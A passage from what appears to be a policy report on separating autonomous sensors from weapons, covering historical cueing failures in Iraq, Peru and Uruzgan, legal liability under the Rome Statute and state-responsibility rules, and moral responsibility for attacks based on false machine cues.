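Soon after 10:00 the American pilot said he was "a little nervous about this". He then suggested following the plane to Iquitos and checking it on the ground before anyone fired, but the rider did not understand him. He told only his co-pilot that the plane was flying too high for a smuggler. At about 10:40 he told the American officer that he did not recommend shooting. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence reports that this officer passed on the concern through an interpreter and was assured that his Peruvian counterpart understood. The joint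 inquiry heard conflicting accounts and could not decide whether the message got across.

The American pilot also wavered. At 10:46 he said that the plane was turning north and was probably illegal. Less than half a minute later he heard Donaldson radioing Iquitos and tried to tell the rider, who answered, "wait a minute". The fatal shots came about a minute and a half after the crew first heard that call. When the Americans told the rider in English and Spanish to stop the attack, he relayed the order at once, but the plane was already on fire.

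The rider, the Peruvian officer at the command post and the general could all have stopped the attack earlier. The Americans had no authority to stop it, and the programme had no procedure for handling a disagreement on board. Participants told the Senate committee's staff that the crew worked together too closely to need one. American managers had once tested the riders' English but had let the practice lapse.

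#### Six years of shortcuts

The CIA Inspector General reviewed all 15 planes that Peru had shot down with American help since 1995 and found violations of the required procedures in every case. The fighter pilots had never given visual signals. In eight earlier cases, nobody had properly established that the plane was carrying drugs, and in six, less than two minutes passed between the first warning and permission to fire. CIA officers told Washington throughout that the programme was following the rules.

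Investigators on the joint inquiry knew of no earlier mistaken attack. That is only mildly reassuring, because people in the programme often failed to identify planes before destroying them and could easily have missed earlier mistakes.

The shortcuts had become more dangerous as the programme changed. In 1995 smugglers flew recognisable routes, and most intercepts began with a tip from police or intelligence. By 1998 the tips had nearly stopped, and the Citation began following unknown planes it happened to find in daylight. The crews still trained as if every target were a smuggler. The American pilot had taken part in 80 to 100 tracking operations in Peru, but this was the first to go beyond radio calls.

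By October 2001, Peru had begun court proceedings against the fighter pilots and the rider. The United States paid the victims $8 million, relying on the CIA's claim that the attack was an aberration. In 2005, the Justice Department declined to prosecute CIA officers after the agency promised adequate administrative action. Salon's *CIA releases report on 2001 plane shootdown over Peru* (2010) reports that 16 current and retired officers received administrative punishments.

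### Uruzgan, Afghanistan, 21 February 2010

The observing aircraft in Uruzgan was an armed Predator drone, but its crew, at a base in Nevada, only watched and described while army helicopters did the shooting. Before dawn, an American special forces team was operating with Afghan troops near the village of Khod. Three vehicles carrying civilians, including women and children, were travelling some miles away. The Predator crew followed the vehicles for several hours and discussed them with the team by radio as a possible Taliban force.

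Image analysts in Florida, who were watching the same video, sent the crew typed messages reporting children. The crew doubted it. In later exchanges the children were described as "adolescents", and people on the radio discussed them as possible fighters. Major General Timothy McHale, who led the US Army's investigation, found that the crew ignored or played down signs that the convoy was not an attacking force. The ground commander therefore heard mostly about men of military age.

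By the time the helicopters attacked, the vehicles had moved away from the American team. The helicopter crews had arrived near the end of the surveillance and relied on what others told them about the convoy. They stopped firing when they saw women among the survivors. Counts of the dead range from about 15 to 23.

The ground commander could have refused to authorise the strike, and the Predator crew could have told him plainly that children were present. McHale also blamed the command posts above the team for failing to analyse the reports and question the threat. General Stanley McChrystal, who commanded the allied forces, reprimanded several officers in Afghanistan and asked the Air Force to investigate the Predator crew.

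### Where the information stopped

| | Northern Iraq | Peru | Uruzgan |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the observing side knew | Black Hawks were in the area | The plane had one engine and was flying steadily into Peru | Analysts had seen children |
| What it passed on | Nothing about the Black Hawks | The plane's position and course, and the wrong number of engines | Men of military age, with some adolescents |
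| What the attackers probably assumed | The AWACS would mention friendly aircraft | Somebody had established that the plane was smuggling drugs | The people watching had identified the passengers |
| Who could have stopped the attack | The pilots or the Airborne Command Element | The Peruvian rider, officer in charge or general | The ground commander |

The attackers' assumptions in the table are partly inferred, but the one in Peru is well documented. According to the U.S. Department of State, joint training was based on the premise that the plane had been identified as a smuggler's before the fighters arrived. The Citation's pilot said he would leave identification to the fighter, so each side expected the other to identify the plane.

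In all three cases, someone on or close to the observing side had information that should have stopped or at least delayed the attack. A better radar or camera might have helped the attackers but would not have fixed the hand-off.

The information was lost in different ways, so the remedies differ. The AWACS crew didn't pass it on, and a rule making one named controller responsible for friendly helicopters might have been enough. In Peru the right description reached the command post, but the Americans there didn't pass it to the Peruvians. One shared report would have exposed the contradiction over whether the plane had one engine or two. In Uruzgan the Predator crew softened the analysts' comments when relaying them to the ground commander. Sending him the original comments would have let him judge the word "children" for himself.

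The attackers' own checks also failed in different ways. The F-15 pilots looked too briefly to see the markings. The Peruvian fighter pilots read the registration, which was the best evidence anyone had, but it was useful only once someone looked it up.

These three attacks were chosen because they went wrong, so they cannot show how often hand-offs fail. They also took place under different rules, one in a no-fly zone, one in a police operation and one in a ground war.

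### What would change with an autonomous observer

Lost context would remain a problem. In Peru, "no flight plan" was a fact about records, but people treated it as evidence of smuggling. An uncrewed vessel could cause the same problem by reporting "no identification signal" if the people receiving the cue took it to mean "hostile". A threshold chosen when hostile boats were common could also stay in place after they became rare, much as the Citation's crews kept treating unknown planes as smugglers after the tips stopped.

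Each side could still assume that the other had checked. An autonomous sensor might make this worse, because an armed crew may think someone at the vessel's control centre has looked at the evidence, while the centre expects the crew to do it. Practical drift would also remain possible, since people would still decide which steps to skip. If a navy required its aircrews to find a contact again before firing but never enforced the rule, crews might stop doing so after a few hundred uneventful patrols.

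Some of the other failures would be easier to prevent. Software could send a friendly helicopter's position to every fighter without two controllers having to agree whose job it was. It could quickly look up the registration OB-1408, and it would not confuse a single-engine plane with a twin-engine one because of poor English. But somebody would have to connect it to an up-to-date register and the right flight plans, and Peru's wall boards and retired radio frequency give little reason to think this would have happened by itself.

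Trsek argues that an autonomous weapon might have spared the Black Hawks because it would have had better optics and a library of images, and could have held its fire unless it reached a set level of confidence. He concedes that it might still have confused fuel tanks with weapons. His argument concerns a machine that shoots, but an autonomous observer could have made a larger difference by alerting the pilots that the helicopters were there.

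The greatest loss in replacing the crew with an automated sensor would be an observer who can raise doubts without being asked. The Citation's pilot noticed that the plane was too high and was flying towards a city, and he proposed a way to find out more without shooting. A classifier can report low confidence, but only on the questions it was designed to answer. One trained to tell floatplanes from other aircraft might have identified this floatplane correctly and with high confidence, without flagging any doubt about whether it belonged to a smuggler.

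Human observers sometimes push for an attack. The CIA Inspector General found that American crews had improperly interfered in at least five earlier shootdowns, usually by encouraging the Peruvians to move faster. In Uruzgan, the Predator crew disputed evidence that children were present. Replacing such observers with a machine would remove some pressure to attack, but also people who might raise doubts.

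Doubt also has to reach someone who can act on it. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence recommended that both governments consider giving American officials the power to end an intercept. An autonomous platform could have a limited version of this power. If its confidence fell or it lost the track, it could send a message suspending permission to fire until a person had looked again. The message would not replace the pilot's judgement, but it would have more effect than his doubts did.

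## Legal liability of those who supply the cue

In a hypothetical war between two countries, an uncrewed vessel belonging to one of them reports a "hostile small boat". A supervisor ashore forwards the cue. An officer on a warship believes it and fires, killing four fishermen whom the software had mistaken for a crew laying mines. The officer decided to fire, but a prosecutor could also look at the supervisor, the commander who set the vessel's threshold and patrol area, and the developer who trained the classifier. The fishermen's families might instead pursue the state that owns the vessel.

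| Party | Legal route | State of mind required | Outcome if everyone made an honest mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisor | Aiding and abetting (Article 25) | The purpose of facilitating a crime | Fails, because there was no crime to assist |
| Commander | Command responsibility (Article 28) | Knew or should have known of subordinates' crimes | Fails for the same reason |
| Developer | Aiding by providing the means (Article 25), or a civil claim | Purpose for the crime, often negligence for the claim | The prosecution fails; the claim depends on national law |
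| State | State responsibility | Usually none beyond what the broken rule requires | May succeed if the state neglected feasible precautions |

Articles 25 and 28 are in the *Rome Statute of the International Criminal Court*, the 1998 treaty that created the court in The Hague. Britain and most of Europe are parties, but the United States, Russia, China and Israel are not.

### The supervisor who forwards a false cue

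The most relevant war crime is intentionally directing an attack against civilians. Under Article 30, a person must act with intent and knowledge unless the statute provides otherwise. A person intends a consequence if she means to cause it or is aware that it will occur in the ordinary course of events. The officer meant to fire, but not at civilians. Article 32 excuses a mistake of fact if it negates the required mental element, and hers does. The mistake doesn't have to be reasonable, although judges may not believe that someone honestly held an absurd belief.

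If the officer committed no crime, the supervisor is not liable for aiding one under Article 25 of the *Rome Statute*, however careless he was. The article applies to a person who assists "for the purpose of facilitating the commission of such a crime", and it requires that someone committed or attempted the crime.

If the supervisor had instead known the label was false and sent it to get the fishermen killed, he would be the principal offender, with the deceived officer as his instrument. Article 25 also covers committing a crime through another person, "regardless of whether that other person is criminally responsible".

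Liability is hardest to decide when a supervisor knows that the cues are often wrong. In the earlier example, 63 per cent of the cues that passed the independent officer's checks were correct, so each attack had a 37 per cent chance of hitting something harmless. If the errors are unrelated, the chance of at least one mistake in ten attacks is 1 − 0.63¹⁰, or about 99 per cent. The supervisor can therefore be almost certain that the system will kill innocent people without being almost certain that any particular attack will. Judges at the court have read "will occur" as requiring virtual certainty, and a prosecutor has to prove a particular crime, so a 99 per cent chance across ten attacks probably would not be enough.

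Other courts may be stricter. The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held, in the case of the Bosnian Serb general Stanislav Galić, that recklessness could be enough to convict someone of attacking civilians. A national court that followed this approach might convict an officer who fired despite knowing the 37 per cent figure, and then consider whether the supervisor had helped her.

Purpose matters when the crew do commit a crime. Suppose the supervisor learns that one warship's crew deliberately fire on fishing boats to clear the area, but keeps sending them positions because that is his job. The Yugoslavia tribunal required only that a helper know the essential elements of the crime and know that he was assisting it, as the Case Matrix Network's *The perpetrator had the purpose of facilitating the commission of the crime* explains. The Rome Statute also requires that he act for the purpose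 of facilitating the crime.

Scheffer (2026) argues in a court brief that the statute can nevertheless be read as requiring only knowledge. He says an accomplice who had to share the killers' intent would be no different from a co-perpetrator. He also relies on Article 30, under which people intend what they know will happen in the ordinary course of events. Summers relies on a different part of Article 30, on meaning to engage in conduct, and concludes that the accomplice must consciously aim to facilitate the crime. The court's first conviction for aiding and abetting, in a 2016 case about bribed witnesses, came closer to Summers's view. The judges required the helper to aim to facilitate the offence, and said that knowing his conduct would assist it was not enough.

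A court might still convict the supervisor under another part of Article 25, which covers intentional contributions to a crime by a group with a common purpose. Under that part, it is enough for the contributor to know that the group intends the crime. Rethinking SLIC's *An arms trade case at the International Criminal Court* argues that this provision could make the dispute over purpose matter much less in practice. Its argument concerns arms suppliers but also fits someone who supplies positions. The provision would not apply in the fishermen's case, because the officer did not intend a crime.

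### The commander who set the threshold

Article 28 has the lowest mental requirement of these provisions. A military commander can be liable if he should have known that his forces were committing crimes, or were about to, and failed to take all necessary and reasonable measures within his power. A prosecutor does not have to show that the commander knew about the crimes or wanted them to happen.

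Article 28 of the Rome Statute makes a commander answer for crimes by forces under his effective control. Software cannot commit a war crime, and an officer who makes an honest mistake has not committed the crime at issue, so the commander had no crime to prevent. Separating the sensor from the weapon adds another obstacle, since the sensor vessel's commander may have no authority over the warship. He can change a setting that lowers the standard of evidence for the warship's crew, even though he may have no power to discipline them.

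If a private company runs the sensors, as it will for the British network Atlantic Net, its manager may count as a civilian superior. Article 28 then makes him liable only if he knew of the crimes or consciously disregarded information that clearly indicated them, and if the crimes concerned activities within his responsibility and control. A manager who never asked how often the cues were wrong would therefore be harder to convict than a naval officer who made the same omission.

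On the fifth rung of the coupling ladder, where a cue launches the weapon, the commander who switches on the connection is himself the attacker. If he reasonably expected only warships in the area, he lacks intent. If he knew that the area was full of fishing boats and that the launcher was virtually certain to treat some of them as targets, he could no longer defend himself by saying that another officer had decided to attack in good faith.

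National military law can punish faults less serious than war crimes. After the 1994 Black Hawk shootdown, a US court martial acquitted an AWACS crew member of dereliction of duty, a charge that did not depend on anyone having committed a war crime.

### The developer

The International Criminal Court can try only natural persons, so a prosecutor could charge an engineer but not her company. Article 25 of the Rome Statute covers assisting a crime, including by "providing the means" for it, which could include supplying software. But the person must have acted for the purpose of facilitating the crime, and an engineer who trained a classifier years before the war presumably just wanted it to work.

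An engineer who hid tests showing that the sensor labelled fishing boats as hostile would be much more blameworthy. But if she hid them to win a contract, her purpose was still not to help kill fishermen. National laws on fraud or manslaughter would fit her conduct better.

The families could also seek damages. In the United States, the Supreme Court's 1988 decision in *Boyle v. United Technologies* protects a military contractor from claims over a design defect if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the contractor warned the government of dangers that it knew about and the government did not. A company that concealed bad test results would lose this defence.

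The supplier of a machine-learning classifier may also have trouble meeting the condition on specifications. The navy might have required the software to recognise 95 per cent of hostile boats, without anyone specifying how it should tell a net from a mine. The company could argue that it met the figure, and the families could reply that the government never approved the feature that caused the deaths. However, American courts have often dismissed claims arising from combat, and foreign families would probably have to overcome that obstacle before anyone examined the software.

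### When only the state is responsible

The result so far is uncomfortable, but it follows from a principle of international criminal law: the heaviest penalties are reserved for people who choose to do wrong. Each person in the fishermen's case chose something that appeared lawful. Article 25 does not affect the separate responsibility of states.

A state answers for the acts of its armed forces, and sometimes for those of contractors acting on its instructions. Victims' families would have to prove that the state broke an obligation, such as the duty to do everything feasible to verify the target, but usually not that any individual intended harm.

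Evidence spread across an organisation can establish such a breach. Suppose a test team knew that the classifier performed badly around fishing fleets, another office moved the vessel into fishing grounds, and the warship's officer received only the classifier's label. No individual had enough information to see the danger, but the navy as a whole had it. The navy could feasibly have passed on the error rate, raised the classifier's threshold or required confirmation from a second sensor.

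If the navy had taken every feasible precaution, the state might not be responsible either. Lawyers disagree about whether a reasonable mistake about a target breaks the rule against attacking civilians. After the US cruiser *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988, killing 290 people, the State Department's legal adviser denied that the United States was legally responsible, because the captain evidently believed that a hostile aircraft was about to attack. The United States offered compensation on humanitarian grounds, and in 1996 it agreed to pay $61.8 million to the Iranian victims' families without admitting liability.

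### When an enemy may attack the people behind the sensor

People who supply a cue can also lose their legal protection from attack. In an armed conflict, an enemy may generally attack members of the armed forces at any time, including sailors who supervise an unarmed vessel from a desk. Civilians doing the same work keep their protection except while they take a direct part in hostilities.

The ICRC's *Direct Participation in Hostilities* (2009) sets out three conditions, all of which an act must meet to count as direct participation. The guidance isn't binding, but it is the most detailed treatment of people who contribute to an attack without firing.

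- **Threshold of harm.** The act must be likely to harm a party's military operations or capacity, or to kill, injure or destroy protected people or objects. Sending tactical targeting information for an attack qualifies.
- **Direct causation.** The act must bring about the harm in one causal step, or be an integral part of a concrete, coordinated operation that does.
- **Belligerent nexus.** The act must be designed to support one party to the conflict and harm another.

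Causation is the difficult condition for a cue to meet, because the officer's decision comes between the cue and the missile launch. The ICRC addresses this with the example of a drone strike, which may involve specialists who fly the aircraft, people who illuminate the target, aircrews who collect data, specialists who control the missiles, radio operators and an overall commander. Few of them would cause the harm alone, but the ICRC considers that all participate directly because they are integral to the same operation. Its other examples of direct participation include "the analysis and transmission of tactical intelligence to attacking forces".

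The contribution also does not have to be indispensable. One of several lookouts at an ambush takes a direct part in hostilities even if the others would have been enough. The experts the ICRC consulted discussed a woman who repeatedly looked into a building to tell attacking forces where enemy troops had taken cover. They thought her status depended on how important her information was for carrying out that particular attack.

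Suppose Britain is at war and a civilian employee of the company running Atlantic Net monitors its hydrophones. She keeps her protection from attack while she builds up a general picture of ship traffic, because that intelligence is not tactical. She loses that protection when she sends a submarine's position to a frigate that is hunting it, because she is then participating directly in hostilities. A routine alert sent before anyone has planned an operation falls between these cases. The better view is probably that she participates directly if she knows an armed force is standing by to act on the alert, but not if it merely enters a database.

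For remote work, the ICRC counts only the act itself and the preparations integral to it as participation. The employee might therefore be a lawful target at her console during the hunt but not on her way home. She could lose that protection if her job regularly consists of cueing attacks. Contractors whom a state incorporates into its forces, formally or in practice, are no longer civilians for this purpose. Most of the experts also thought that contractors become members of a state's armed forces if the state authorises them to participate directly. A contract meant to regularise her work could therefore expose her to attack at any time.

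If she is still a civilian when she participates, she also lacks combatants' immunity from prosecution for lawful acts of war. An enemy that captured her could prosecute her under its own law for helping to sink the submarine, although participating in hostilities is not in itself a war crime.

Developers are usually protected from attack because the ICRC treats research and design as indirect participation in hostilities. An engineer who improves a classifier for general use keeps that protection, but one who retunes it to find a particular convoy for a planned ambush is probably participating directly. Someone wholly unaware of her role also stays protected, so if a navy secretly tapped a marine biologist's whale recordings, the enemy could not lawfully attack her for it.

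The platform has no such personal protection. An object is a military objective if it makes an effective contribution to military action and its destruction, capture or neutralisation offers a definite military advantage. A naval vessel built to find submarines meets this test easily in wartime. A company's research ship could meet it by joining the navy's surveillance, even if it is unarmed.

An object can be a lawful target even when the people with it are not. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian driving a truck of ammunition from a factory to a port. An enemy may attack the truck, but the driver remains protected and the attacker must count his probable death as civilian harm. An uncrewed vessel has nobody aboard, so it raises this problem only for people nearby. Its control centre ashore may also be a military objective, but an attacker would have to weigh the lives of protected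 staff and anyone in the surrounding buildings.

These rules do not permit attacks in peacetime. A country that objects to a surveillance vessel off its coast cannot treat it as a wartime target merely because it might cue a warship later.

### Sending cues to another country's forces

When the sensor and the weapon belong to different states, the cueing state may be responsible for helping its partner break the law. Under Article 16 of the UN International Law Commission's 2001 articles on state responsibility, a state is responsible for aiding another's wrongful act if it knows the circumstances of the act and if the act would also be wrongful if the aiding state had committed it. The International Court of Justice has accepted this rule as customary law.

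States and lawyers disagree about how much the helper must know or want:

- **Purpose.** The commission's own commentary says that a state must give the aid with a view to facilitating the wrongful act.
- **Knowledge.** The text of Article 16 mentions only knowledge. In Just Security's *The International Law Obligation of States to Stop Intelligence Support*, three lawyers argue that a state satisfies the rule if it goes ahead knowing that its partner intends unlawful strikes and that its intelligence will facilitate them.
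- **Risk.** They add that complicity rules within human rights law may require only a conscious risk, because the right to life is at stake, though they acknowledge that this is unsettled.

Requiring purpose would excuse almost every supplier, since states usually share cues for some respectable reason. Holding suppliers liable for accepting any risk would make sharing difficult, because every armed force sometimes makes mistakes. The middle standard is easier to apply after the recipient has announced a policy, or has repeatedly done the same thing, than after one doubtful attack.

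Article 16 also applies more readily to true cues than to false ones. If a state sends an ally the correct position of a boat, knowing that the ally will unlawfully kill the people aboard, its knowledge makes it complicit. If it sends an incorrect label in good faith, it doesn't know the circumstances that make the attack wrongful, so complicity is a poor description of its part in the mistake. The ally may still be responsible for failing to check the label, and the cueing state for breaching its own duties.

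### The 1994 opinion

The US Justice Department's *United States Assistance to Countries that Shoot Down Civil Aircraft* (1994) is the most closely reasoned government analysis of cueing a partner, and it came seven years before the shootdown of the missionaries in Peru. The United States was giving Colombia and Peru information, some of it in real time, to help them find aircraft suspected of smuggling drugs. Peru had fired on such aircraft, and Colombia had announced that it would destroy them. The Pentagon suspended several assistance programmes on 1 May 1994, and the Justice Department issued its formal opinion on 14 July.

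Its lawyers began with the Aircraft Sabotage Act, which Congress passed in 1984, a year after a Soviet fighter shot down Korean Air Lines Flight 007. The act made it a crime to destroy a civil aircraft wilfully. The lawyers concluded that it covered foreign police and soldiers and had no exception for smugglers' aircraft, so a correct cue was no defence. An American who helped Peru destroy a plane carrying cocaine could be assisting a crime, just like one who helped destroy a plane carrying missionaries.

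They also rejected the idea that planes with painted-over registrations fell outside the act. Hiding a number does not cancel the registration, and the interceptors had no reliable way to tell in flight whether a plane was registered.

The lawyers then divided aiding and abetting into knowledge of the illegal activity, a desire to help it succeed, and some act of helping. They found a serious risk on each point.

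On knowledge, they thought the United States could normally assume that other governments would obey the law and had no general duty to investigate their secret intentions. But Colombia had announced its policy, and Peru's practice was obvious. An official who suspected the truth and avoided confirming it would be treated as knowing it.

Desire was harder to prove, because Washington could say that it opposed the shootdowns. The Justice Department thought such a statement might not be enough. It cited a court's example of someone who sells petrol knowing that the customer will use it to make firebombs for terrorists. When someone knowingly gives direct and essential help to a very serious crime, a court may infer that he wants it to succeed. American tracking was essential to the intercepts, and Colombia and Peru would have struggled to replace it. Inferring desire this way brings purpose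 close to knowledge, much as Scheffer wants to do with the Rome Statute.

Providing flight data plainly counted as assistance, so that element was the easiest to establish. The lawyers advised agencies not to provide information or other assistance if there was a "reasonably foreseeable possibility" that either country would use it to shoot down civil aircraft, unless the United States had reliable assurances.

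A promise to stop all unlawful shootdowns would be enough if it came from an official who could bind the government and a senior American official had good reason to believe it. A promise merely not to use American information in shootdowns would need much more support:

- Both governments would have to agree to use the information only for searches, seizures and arrests on the ground.
- American personnel would have to know in detail how their partner was using it.
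- After any shooting, they would have to be able to verify whether it had played a part.
- The agreement would have to end the assistance if the partner seriously violated it.

These conditions would be useful for any cue sent to an ally. The requirement to check afterwards is especially hard to meet, because once a partner has merged several countries' data into one track, nobody may be able to separate out the American contribution.

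The lawyers limited their conclusions. They did not think the act covered American forces during hostilities, so it would not apply to the *Vincennes* case, and they allowed for the defence of people facing an immediate threat. But in a footnote on international law they went further, writing that providing information may itself be wrongful when the circumstances "clearly indicate a serious risk" that the recipient will use it for a wrongful act. That is close to the risk standard still disputed today.

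### Congress grants immunity

In 1994, Congress responded with *Official immunity for authorized employees and agents*, a provision of the US Code. It allows Americans to assist another country's interceptions if the president determines that drug trafficking poses an extraordinary threat to that country's national security. The country must also have appropriate procedures to prevent innocent deaths, including effective means of identifying and warning an aircraft before anyone uses force. The provision bars civil claims over the assistance too.

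The immunity depends heavily on a judgement about procedures made before any particular flight. In Peru the required procedures existed, but the CIA Inspector General found violations in all 15 shootdowns he reviewed. The law also requires reasonable suspicion that an aircraft is primarily engaged in drug trafficking, so one could argue that the immunity did not cover some attacks. No criminal court ruled on that argument, because the Justice Department decided in 2005 not to prosecute CIA officers.

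The Justice Department's *Memorandum Opinion for the Deputy Legal Adviser* (2004) concluded that a private contractor ordinarily would not be criminally liable under American law for assisting certain foreign interception programmes. That conclusion does not settle whether the United States broke international law, and it does not bind other countries' courts.

### Intelligence on suspected drug boats

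In September 2025 the United States began killing people on boats that it suspected of carrying drugs. Britain had for years helped locate such boats so that the US Coast Guard could stop them, detain the crews and seize the drugs. *UK suspends some intelligence sharing with US over boat strike concerns* (Bertrand, 2025) quotes unnamed sources as saying that British officials considered the strikes illegal and stopped sharing this intelligence about a month after the strikes began, to avoid complicity. The British sensors could have been reporting the same boats in the same way as before, but the United States had changed what it did with the reports.

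Both governments played down reports that Britain had suspended intelligence sharing over the boat strikes. Reuters' *Rubio denies reporting that UK cut off intel sharing over boat strikes* (2025) says that Marco Rubio, the US secretary of state, said nothing had happened to impede American operations. That could be true even if Britain had stopped sending some information. According to K24 Digital's *UK denies stopping intelligence sharing on drug traffickers with US*, the British foreign secretary, Yvette Cooper, declined to discuss intelligence but pointed out that Rubio had dismissed some of the reports. Her answer neither confirmed nor clearly denied a suspension.

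Other partners also publicly distanced themselves from the strikes. Canada said its work with the Coast Guard was separate from them. Colombia's president, Gustavo Petro, ordered his security services to suspend communications with their American counterparts while the attacks continued. Himes and Castro (2025), two Democratic members of Congress, noted his order in a letter to the director of national intelligence.

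The Trump administration says it is in an armed conflict with the cartels and may lawfully kill their members. The Intercept (2025) reports that a classified Justice Department opinion was meant to protect the personnel involved from prosecution. Lawyers writing for Just Security reply that drug trafficking is not armed violence and that the targeted groups do not appear to have organised armed forces. Human rights law would then apply, and it permits lethal force only as a last resort against a grave and imminent threat. The Coast Guard's long record of stopping such boats is strong evidence that killing the crews was not a last resort.

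If they are right, even a perfectly accurate cue could contribute to an unlawful killing. They argue that after 20 announced strikes no partner could plausibly claim ignorance, and that diplomatic assurances probably would not reduce the legal risk enough. The 1994 opinion allowed more reliance on assurances, but only with access to the partner's operations and a way to check each shooting. An ally that sends a boat's position to a shared task force may have neither.

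Britain continued to support American operations at sea in other ways. *UK sees Russia tanker seizure as show of Europe's role* (Milligan and Wickham, 2026) reports that in January 2026 it provided surveillance, naval support and bases for the seizure of a Russian-flagged tanker. Britain could consistently give this help while refusing to help destroy vessels. More awkwardly for the British government, *UK military personnel served on US warships during Caribbean strikes* (Overton, 2026) uses defence ministry records to show that British personnel were aboard American warships in the Caribbean during the campaign. Their presence does not show that they supplied targeting information, but it makes their duties relevant to any claim of complicity.

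The strikes have continued. One on 30 November 2026 killed six people, according to *US kills 6 in alleged drug boat strike as legal concerns persist* (Ceder, 2026).

### The Ramstein judgment

Germany's Federal Constitutional Court considered a more passive form of help on 15 July 2025, in a case brought by two Yemeni men who had lost relatives in an American drone strike in 2012. The United States passed data between drones and their operators through a satellite relay station at its Ramstein air base in Germany, and the men wanted the German government to ensure that this use of the base complied with international law.

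The court held that Germany's constitution can require the government to protect people abroad from another state's attacks. This duty arises only if there is a sufficient connection to German state authority and a serious danger that the other state will systematically violate the international law that protects life. The judges rejected the complaint because they did not find such a danger. They left open whether relaying the data through Ramstein created a sufficient connection.

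This ruling concerned German constitutional duties, not Article 16, and the relay station did not detect or label anyone. A German-run sensor that found a target and sent its position to American forces would be much more closely connected to the attack. But claimants would still have to show a danger of systematic violations, and one false cue would not establish that.

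## Moral responsibility and meaningful human control when the roles are split

In the case of the four fishermen, criminal law may find nobody guilty, because everyone involved made an honest mistake. Moral responsibility reaches further, since people can deserve blame for carelessness that breaks no criminal law. Those who defend the split between sensor and weapon believe that it keeps this responsibility with people. Their argument has three premises:

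1. The sensor cannot apply force.
2. A person on the armed side decides whether to attack.
3. Whoever makes that decision knowingly and freely is responsible for the attack.

Responsibility for the attack therefore stays with people. This follows only if the person on the armed side decides knowingly and freely, and a false cue puts that in doubt. Most of the relevant philosophers wrote about armed robots or civilian machines, so applying their theories to a cue takes an extra step.

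### "The sensor cannot apply force"

The main objection to treating an unarmed sensor vessel as separate from the attack is that choosing what to report already shapes who is attacked. If the vessel labels a boat hostile, the people on board may be killed within minutes, while a boat it never flags is probably safe. Van Diggelen, van den Bosch and colleagues (2023), in *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams*, say much the same of software that sorts contacts into friendly and hostile, since people further down the chain may use force because of it. They want machines to make no moral decisions, and they rule out any autonomous behaviour that influences the outcome of such a decision. A vessel that filters its own contacts would fail that test whether or not it was armed.

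But so would a weather forecast, and a very broad legal definition of a weapon has the same problem. *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) points out that any piece of information may influence the person who assesses it.

The better-known reply is that scouts have always influenced attacks without making the decision to attack. A lookout who shouts "periscope" picks out the target, but the captain decides whether to sink the submarine. That distinction seems right, but the lookout is a person and bears some responsibility for what he reports. If he shouted without looking properly, his captain could ask him what he saw, blame him and stop relying on him. Software cannot take over his share of the responsibility, so somebody who trained, tested or deployed it has to.

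People also regard scouting as a serious part of fighting. Devitt (2021) retells a story from the former US soldier Paul Scharre in *Normative Epistemology for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*. An Afghan girl herding goats circled his sniper team and radioed its position to the Taliban. The soldiers did not shoot her, although a machine programmed to kill might lawfully have done so. A cue reading "enemy scout, transmitting" would have been accurate but left out that she was a child.

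So the premise is true, but the sensor may still have a part in the attack. The premise does give defenders of the split one solid argument, because a fault in the vessel's software cannot kill anyone unless somebody else fails to catch the false cue, whereas on an armed autonomous vessel the same fault might be enough.

### "A person on the armed side decides"

The person may formally make the decision but exercise little judgment in making it. The United States makes this point when explaining why its policy refers to human judgment instead of human control. *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (2020) quotes the US explanation that an operator who reflexively approves recommended strikes exercises "little, if any, judgment over the use of force".

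A defender of splitting the roles can answer that even a passive officer is free to refuse, because she answers to her own commander, not to the vessel, and has her own rules on when to fire. She may also find it easier to doubt a report from another unit than a prompt from her own weapon. This is plausible but would need testing.

The watch officer's freedom to refuse a label helps only if she can tell when she should. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) observe that someone may be able to intervene in a process and still lack the information or options to influence it properly. If the officer sees only three labels on her screen, she can refuse any of them, but she has no more reason to refuse the false one than the true ones.

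The premise as stated is false on the fifth rung of the ladder of coupling, because nobody decides whether to attack the particular target.

### "Whoever decides knowingly and freely is responsible"

Hardly anyone would reject this, but the officer who killed the fishermen did not know what she was doing in the relevant sense. *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* (Kozlovski, 2025) discusses a similar civilian case, taken from Baum and colleagues. Herbert, an executive, rejects a job applicant, April, because accredited software recommends rejecting her. He has good reason to think the software is fair, but it is biased against Black women.

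Kozlovski distinguishes accountability (deserving blame or praise) from answerability (being able to explain the action). He also considers attributability, or whether the action reflects the person's own values. Herbert appears to escape all three. He did not know that he was discriminating, he can explain why he trusted the software but not why it rejected April, and the rejection shows no prejudice on his part. The officer could say the same. She did not know the men were fishing, cannot explain why the software mistook nets for mines, and had no wish to harm civilians.

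The comparison is a little too kind to her. Herbert risked treating someone unfairly, while she knew she was trying to kill people, so she owed them much more care. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of someone who settles an important matter by tossing a coin. That person has knowingly chosen a random procedure and cannot blame the coin. Likewise, an officer who knows that only one in six cues is correct, and fires on the label alone, is responsible for the result.

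Her excuse is good only if she had reason to think the cues were reliable, which depends largely on what her navy told her. Devitt (2023), in *Meaningful Human Command*, argues that a commander who is given partial information to suit somebody's agenda is not autonomous enough to be morally responsible. If an official kept the error rate from her, much of the blame moves to that official. A person would still be responsible, consistent with the argument, but it would not be the person who decided to attack.

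### When nobody seems to be responsible

Some philosophers think that sometimes nobody is responsible for the harm a machine does. In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Matthias argued that we can justly hold someone responsible only if she knows the relevant facts and has enough control over what happens. The operator of an ordinary machine can learn from the manual what it will do, so control passes from the manufacturer to her. But a machine that learns while it works may change in ways that neither can predict. If it then does harm, Matthias thinks nobody had enough control to be responsible, and he calls this the responsibility gap.

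One of Matthias's examples is close to a false cue. A system learns to recognise lung cancer in microscope images. Its builders make it very unlikely to miss a cancer, and accept more false alarms in return. Matthias thinks nobody can justly blame the programmer for those false alarms if the system's limits are known in advance. He also thinks a human expert could not check every diagnosis, because the system is meant for places without a senior pathologist.

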